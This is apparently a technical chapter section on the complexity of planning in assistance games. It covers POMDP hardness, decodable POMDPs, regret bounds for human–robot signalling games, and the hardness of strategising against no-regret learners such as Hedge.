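Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a limited number of steps in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026), exact planning is PSPACE-hard even if each state always produces the same observation. Finding the best plan among simpler ones that react only to the latest observation is still NP-hard.

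When the human follows a fixed policy, the robot faces a POMDP in which the human's hidden goal never changes. Fern and Tadepalli proved in 2010 that planning in this special case is PSPACE-complete, as it is for POMDPs in general, even if every action has only one possible outcome. A robot can therefore know exactly how a person behaves and still have no known fast way to compute its best plan.

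Planning gets easier if each observation reveals a lot about the hidden state. Dobson and colleagues call a POMDP $\rho$-decodable if a guess based only on the latest observation can be right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the true state is. For any fixed $\rho$, their algorithm finds a plan within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward in time

$$\left(\frac{A\,O\,S\,H}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(\log(H/\varepsilon)/\rho)}$$

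multiplied by a polynomial. Here $A$, $O$ and $S$ are the numbers of actions, observations and states, and $H$ is the number of steps. This is quasipolynomial time, which lies between polynomial and exponential. For an input of size $n = 1{,}000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about 10³⁰, while $2^n$ is about 10³⁰¹.

The algorithm adds a hypothetical guess after every observation. If a guess were known to be right, the planner could discard everything that happened before it. It isn't known which guesses were right, but at least one of the last few almost certainly was. The planner therefore keeps only the recent history and a probability distribution over when the last correct guess occurred.

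The recent history can still be long. For a task of 1,000 steps, with $\rho = 0.5$ and an allowed error of 1 in the total reward, the formula gives 61 steps. Even with two hidden states and four actions on each side, there are more than 10⁹¹ possible histories of that length.

Assistance games can also have a very small $\rho$. If the food is visible and the human's action is the only clue to her recipe, any guessing rule can name just one recipe per action. Its success probabilities, added up over all the recipes, can't exceed the number of human actions, so

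$$\rho \le \frac{|A^H|}{|\Theta|}$$

With four actions and 400 recipes, $\rho$ is at most 1 percent. In the Minecraft task from Laidlaw and colleagues, where possible houses far outnumber actions, it is practically zero. The robot can still work out the house from many actions together, but the theorem does not use the fact that the goal stays the same.

Dobson and colleagues also mention earlier work on POMDPs in which every belief the robot could reach is close to one in a small sample. Planning is efficient for these POMDPs too, and point-based planners have their tightest error bounds on them.

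### A lower bound that lost its foundation

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) gave an earlier algorithm of this kind, under a stricter condition on the observations. It also showed that quasipolynomial time is the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables.

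The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, which a Claude model discovered and which has a formal version in the proof checker Lean. The lower bound for POMDPs therefore no longer has support, though Dobson and colleagues still cite it in their November 2026 paper and extend it to decodable POMDPs. The bound might be true for some other reason, but as things stand, a polynomial-time algorithm for either kind of POMDP is possible.

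The refutation does not change running times in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

The PSPACE and NP results above don't depend on the hypothesis, and neither do the hardness results in the rest of this section. The refutation doesn't show that P equals NP, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential time without being polynomial, for instance by taking $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps.

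### Agreeing on what an action means

The modified Bellman update saves an exponential factor when the human always picks her best action, but the number of robot plans still grows exponentially with the number of human actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that no fast algorithm can avoid this difficulty completely, even in a one-step game, and shows how close one can get.

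In this model, a human and a robot play the same one-step game $T$ times. In each round, the human sees her current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts, and the robot sees her action and responds. Both then see the shared reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Her preference can change from round to round, but the sequence of preferences cannot depend on what the players do.

For example, suppose the human wants one of several breakfasts each morning. She can put out a bowl or a plate, and the robot then brings one of several trays. She and the robot both earn 1 if the tray contains the breakfast she wants and 0 otherwise. The bowl and the plate don't affect the reward directly, so they are useful only as signals, and she and the robot have to settle on what each one means.

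Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned:

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi^H,\, \pi^R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi^H, \pi^R; \theta^{(t)}\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi^H_t, \pi^R_t; \theta^{(t)}\big)$$

The human's policy assigns an action to each preference, and the robot's policy assigns a response to each human action. The number of possible policy pairs is $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|^{|A^H|}$. With 50 breakfasts, ten signals and 20 trays, that is about 10⁶³.

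The first factor disappears for the same reason as in the modified update. Once the robot has a policy, the human's best reply is to choose, for each preference, the signal that brings the best tray. The remaining task is to choose the robot's policy, which is a set of signal–tray pairs with exactly one tray per signal. If $S$ is a set of such pairs, its value to someone with preference $\theta$ is

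$$V_\theta(S) = \max_{(a^H,\, a^R) \in S} r(a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Adding a pair never lowers this value, but it helps less when the set is large, because the set may already contain what she wants. Functions with diminishing returns like this are called submodular, and good approximate methods exist for maximising them.

The method used here first lets the robot assign fractions of several trays to each signal. This relaxed problem is concave, so standard algorithms can solve it. The method then turns the fractions into probabilities and uses them to pick one tray at random for each signal.

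This last step can lose value. Suppose there are $k$ signals and $k$ trays, and each tray suits a different $1/k$ of the breakfasts. The best policy uses a different tray for each signal and satisfies every preference. In the relaxed problem, giving every signal an equal share of every tray looks just as good, because the shares of each tray add up to 1. If the algorithm then draws a tray for each signal independently, it misses any particular tray with probability

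$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

This is 25 percent for two signals and 35 percent for ten, approaching $1/e$, or about 37 percent, as the number of signals grows. With many signals, the pair therefore gets about $1 - 1/e$, or 63 percent, of the best possible reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can guarantee this fraction in every such game, apart from a regret that becomes negligible per round.

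### Learning the agreement separately

In the repeated game, the human and the robot have to learn their policies without a shared controller. In the proposed solution, the human simulates an algorithm that chooses both policies and then plays her own part. The robot runs a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm for each human action, such as one for the bowl and one for the plate. It needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it has seen.

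The robot has to relearn its responses each time the human changes her policy. The pair's regret is therefore at most the regret of the simulated algorithm, plus what the robot loses while it adapts, plus a small allowance for unlikely runs with too many changes. The human's algorithm is designed to change policy rarely and the robot's to adapt quickly, so the total regret grows in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms.

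The rate improves to $T^{1/2}$ if the human and the robot agree beforehand on a code. When the human wants the robot to change policy, she uses a sequence of actions to spell out the new one. No algorithm can improve on this dependence on $T$, apart from logarithms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret per round falls to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds at the slower rate (27 years at one breakfast a day) and after 100 rounds at the faster one.

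The robot could realistically carry out its half of this scheme, but few people would run an optimisation algorithm before choosing between a bowl and a plate. The robot also sees the reward after every round, unlike the robot in the assistive bandit.

The guarantee also fails if her preferences can change in response to earlier rounds. Suppose there are three breakfasts and two signals, and an opponent picks which breakfast she wants each day after seeing how the pair has played. Since the human and the robot choose their policies separately, the opponent can always find a breakfast that they get right at most half the time. In hindsight, some fixed code would have been right at least two thirds of the time, and more computing power can't close this gap. Real preferences are unlikely to change in such an adversarial way, but they can respond to what a robot does, as Carroll and colleagues'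 example of Bob showed.

### Why 63 percent is the limit

A better fraction than $1 - 1/e$ would require a fast algorithm for the maximum coverage problem. In this problem, the input is a collection of sets and a number $k$, and the aim is to pick $k$ sets that together contain as many items as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish between two cases:

- some $k$ sets contain every item;
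- no $k$ sets contain more than slightly over 63 percent of the items.

Any coverage problem can be turned into a breakfast game. The items become breakfasts, the sets become trays, and the human has $k$ possible signals. The robot can use at most $k$ different trays, one for each signal, so the largest number of preferences that a pair of policies can satisfy equals the largest number of items that $k$ sets can cover.

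If a fast pair of learning algorithms could reach 70 percent of the best possible reward, someone could test which case holds by running them on this game with breakfasts drawn at random. If some $k$ trays contained everything, the pair would eventually satisfy about 70 percent of requests, which is impossible in the other case. Because the test relies on random draws, it would show that RP equals NP. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that unless RP equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible reward with regret that becomes negligible after a polynomial number of rounds.

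The human and the robot in this game want the same thing, and neither makes mistakes. The problem is hard because there are too few signals, so the pair must decide which preferences should share one. If the human had a separate signal for every breakfast, the problem would be trivial. The action-separable games of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this difficulty in a similar way, because no two goals share a best action.

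The result also applies to the exact planners for a perfectly rational human. Unless P equals NP, no update can make planning time polynomial in the number of the human's actions for every assistance game.

### Steering a person who learns

The robot faces a different difficulty when only the human learns. Even if it knows both players' payoffs and her exact learning rule, it has to consider how each action will affect her later choices.

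Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, is one of the best-known learning rules. The learner keeps a running total $S_b$ of what each action $b$ would have earned so far and chooses $b$ with probability

$$P(b) = \frac{\exp(\eta\, S_b)}{\sum_{b'} \exp(\eta\, S_{b'})}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is Boltzmann choice with past totals in place of Q-values. A Boltzmann-rational human reacts to what the robot will do next, but a Hedge learner reacts only to what it has already done.

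With a suitable learning rate, Hedge is a no-regret algorithm. Its total payoff falls short of that of the best single action in hindsight by an amount that grows more slowly than $T$, so the average shortfall tends to zero. Hedge is also mean-based, which means it rarely picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Formally, if one action's total is more than $\gamma T$ below another's, Hedge picks the worse action with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

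*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) uses a small game to show how a player can exploit this. The version below replaces one of the original payoffs with 0.1. Each cell lists the robot's payoff first, then the human's.

| Robot's action | Human plays left | Human plays middle | Human plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

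The robot gains only if it plays bottom while she plays right. If it commits to playing bottom more than half the time, her best response is middle, and the robot loses 2 every round. If it plays bottom exactly half the time, middle and right are equally good for her, and even if she picks right, the robot's gains and losses cancel out. One-shot Stackelberg commitment is therefore worth 0.

Over 1,000 rounds, the robot can do much better. It plays top for the first 500, so her totals reach 50 for left, −500 for middle and 0 for right. It then switches to bottom. After 50 more rounds, the total for left drops to 0 and right takes the lead. Middle gains 1 per round but catches up only at the end. If she always picks the action with the highest total, she plays right for about 450 rounds and the robot earns about 900.

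She has no regret in the technical sense, because her total payoff is about 0 and no single action would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds. But in the 450 rounds when she played right, she would have earned 450 by playing middle. A learner with no swap regret avoids this mistake, because replacing one of its actions with another in every round where it used that action would not have earned it much more. Deng and colleagues prove that nobody can earn significantly more than the commitment value from such a learner.

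### How hard it is to find the best sequence

Deng and colleagues show that steering a mean-based learner amounts to moving her list of totals through space, but they leave open how to find the best path. This isn't difficult in a small game with a Hedge learner. Her totals depend only on how many times the robot has played each action, so the planner can tabulate every combination of counts. The game above has about 500,000 combinations over 1,000 rounds. With 21 robot actions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴¹ at the end of the last round alone.

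Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for planning against a Hedge learner can guarantee an average reward per round within a certain small constant of the best possible. This holds even if the learner learns slowly and the number of actions is only a small power of the number of rounds, $T$.

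Their proof starts from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. They suggested that the Exponential Time Hypothesis might extend the result to even smaller games. The hypothesis has since been refuted, so it can't be used for that extension, but their theorem still holds.

In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extend the theorem to every mean-based learner whose $\gamma$ shrinks fast enough. They also let the planner randomise in every round, but still compare its result with the best deterministic sequence. Randomising makes one-shot commitment easy to compute, but it doesn't help here.

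Their proof uses the independent set problem, in which the input is a network of points and the aim is to choose as many as possible without choosing two that are linked. In the game they build, the robot can earn a reward from a point by activating it and then harvesting it, but the human's behaviour prevents it from harvesting two linked points. The robot has a setup action, and an activate and a harvest action for each point. The human has these actions:

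- a neutral action, whose total stays at 0;
- a target for each point, which earns the robot 1 if it harvests that point at the same time;
- an alarm for each point and each link, which earns the robot nothing.

Suppose the network has three points in a row, with A linked to B and B linked to C. The robot plays setup for 300 rounds, which lowers the totals of all the targets and alarms. It then activates A for 150 rounds and harvests it for 50. Activating a point raises the totals of its target and alarms, while harvesting it lowers only the target's total. The table shows the human's totals after each stage, with two options for what the robot activates next.

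| Human's action | After setup | After activating A | After harvesting A | If B is next | If C is next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | −100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target B | −100 | −100 | −100 | 50 | −100 |
| Target C | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | 50 |
| Alarm for link A–B | −150 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Alarm for link B–C | −150 | −150 | −150 | 0 | 0 |

While the robot harvests A, target A has the highest total, so the human plays it and the robot earns about 50. If the robot activates C next, it can earn about 50 again. If it activates B instead, the total of the alarm for the link between A and B rises above that of target B, so the human plays the alarm and the robot earns nothing. The alarm for each single point, which the table omits, stops the robot from activating one point for longer and harvesting it more.

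It is harder to show that no other sequence gets around the alarms, for example by mixing many actions in every round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis compare the number of times the robot has activated each point with the setup level, which is the number of setup rounds divided by the number of points. A point qualifies if its count is at least 0.9 times the setup level and each neighbour's count is at most 0.6 times the setup level. They divide the game into periods in which the setup level grows by a factor of less than 1.5. Since 0.6 × 1.5 is 0.9 and counts never fall, two linked points can't both qualify in the same period, so the points that qualify in any period form an independent set.

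The robot's reward depends on the size of the largest of these sets. With $N$ points, an independent set of size $m$ lets the robot earn about $m/(6N)$ per round, and a sequence whose largest extracted set has size $m$ can earn at most about $6m/N$. These bounds differ by a factor of 36, and it is NP-hard to distinguish between certain networks whose largest independent sets differ in size by a factor of at least 128. A planner that always came close to the best total would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

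### When a learner is easy to plan for

In a zero-sum game, where the robot gains exactly what the human loses, the robot plays nearly optimally if in each round it best responds to the probabilities with which she is about to choose. Its expected payoff in each round is then at least the value of the game, which is the average payoff it can guarantee against any opponent. Over $T$ rounds, no sequence of actions can earn more than $T$ times that value plus her regret, so this rule falls short of the best sequence by at most her regret.

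If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the human partner has $m$ actions, a well-tuned Hedge learner has regret of at most $\sqrt{T \ln(m)/2}$ over $T$ rounds. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 74, or less than 0.01 per round. The rule is fast as long as the robot can compute her next move quickly.

In other games, the robot can at least get the commitment value. For two players with known payoffs, a series of linear programs finds the best commitment in polynomial time. Deng and colleagues prove that repeating a slightly adjusted version of this commitment earns almost the same value against any no-regret learner, if none of her actions is redundant. The robot can't do significantly better if she has no swap regret or only two actions. The hardness results therefore concern the extra reward available from learners that can be steered.

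Other cases are manageable because the learner remembers little, as with win-stay-lose-shift. Assos and colleagues also list efficient methods for particular auctions and contracts.

If the robot doesn't know the human's payoffs, even finding the best commitment can take many rounds of play. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed is polynomial in the number of actions against any learner with no swap regret, but at least exponential against a mean-based one. A faster computer wouldn't reduce the number of rounds, because the robot has to wait for the human's behaviour to change.

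The hardness of steering doesn't necessarily carry over to a human and a robot with the same reward. In the activate-and-harvest game, the two players have separate payoffs, and the human loses 1 exactly when the robot earns 1.

A short original argument shows that the task is easy if the robot knows the shared reward. The robot finds the largest payoff in the table and plays its part of that combination in every round. The human could then earn this maximum in every round by always playing her part, so her total falls short of what that would earn by at most her regret. The robot receives the same total as the human, and no sequence of actions could earn more than the maximum in every round.

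The breakfast game shows that a shared reward no longer makes planning easy when the robot doesn't know the goal. Neither that result nor the steering proofs establish how hard it is to help a Hedge learner whose goal the robot doesn't know.

### Guarantees for each kind of human

The hardness results in the table describe worst cases, so a planner may still solve many individual problems quickly. Most of the results also depend on the unproven assumption that P or RP differs from NP. The POMDP result depends on the weaker assumption that P differs from PSPACE, which is also unproven.

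| Kind of human | Assumption | Best known guarantee | Known obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | The robot knows the policy | Exact plan from a POMDP solver, in exponential time or worse | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed policy, revealing actions | One action identifies the hidden state with probability at least $\rho$ | Within any chosen error in quasipolynomial time | $\rho$ is tiny when goals far outnumber actions; the old lower bound relied on a false hypothesis |
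| Perfect maximiser, shared reward | She knows her goal and the robot's plan | Exact plan, without a search over her decision rules | NP-hard to guarantee more than 63 percent of the best reward, even with one step |
| Perfect maximiser, action-separable game | One round of mutual reasoning | Optimal pair of policies in polynomial time | Excludes games in which goals share a best action |
| Boltzmann-rational, shared reward | She knows the robot's plan | Correct value for every plan considered | Standard pruning can discard the best plan |
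| Partner in a repeated one-step game | Preferences don't react to play, and both sides run the algorithm | 63 percent of the best reward, with regret of order $T^{3/4}$, or $T^{1/2}$ with a shared code | A higher fraction would require RP = NP |
| Quantal attacker | The defender can assign patrols freely | Within any chosen error in polynomial time | Scheduling constraints lead to integer programs |
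| No-regret learner, zero-sum game | The robot can compute her next move | Within her regret of the best sequence | None if her moves are quick to compute |
| No-regret learner, known shared reward | The robot knows the payoffs | Within her regret of the best sequence | Doesn't cover hidden goals |
| Learner with no swap regret, or with two actions | Known payoffs and no redundant actions | Nearly optimal through repeated commitment | The robot must first learn her payoffs if it doesn't know them |
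| Mean-based learner, separate payoffs | Known payoffs and no regret | At least about the commitment value | NP-hard to come within a small constant per round of the best sequence |
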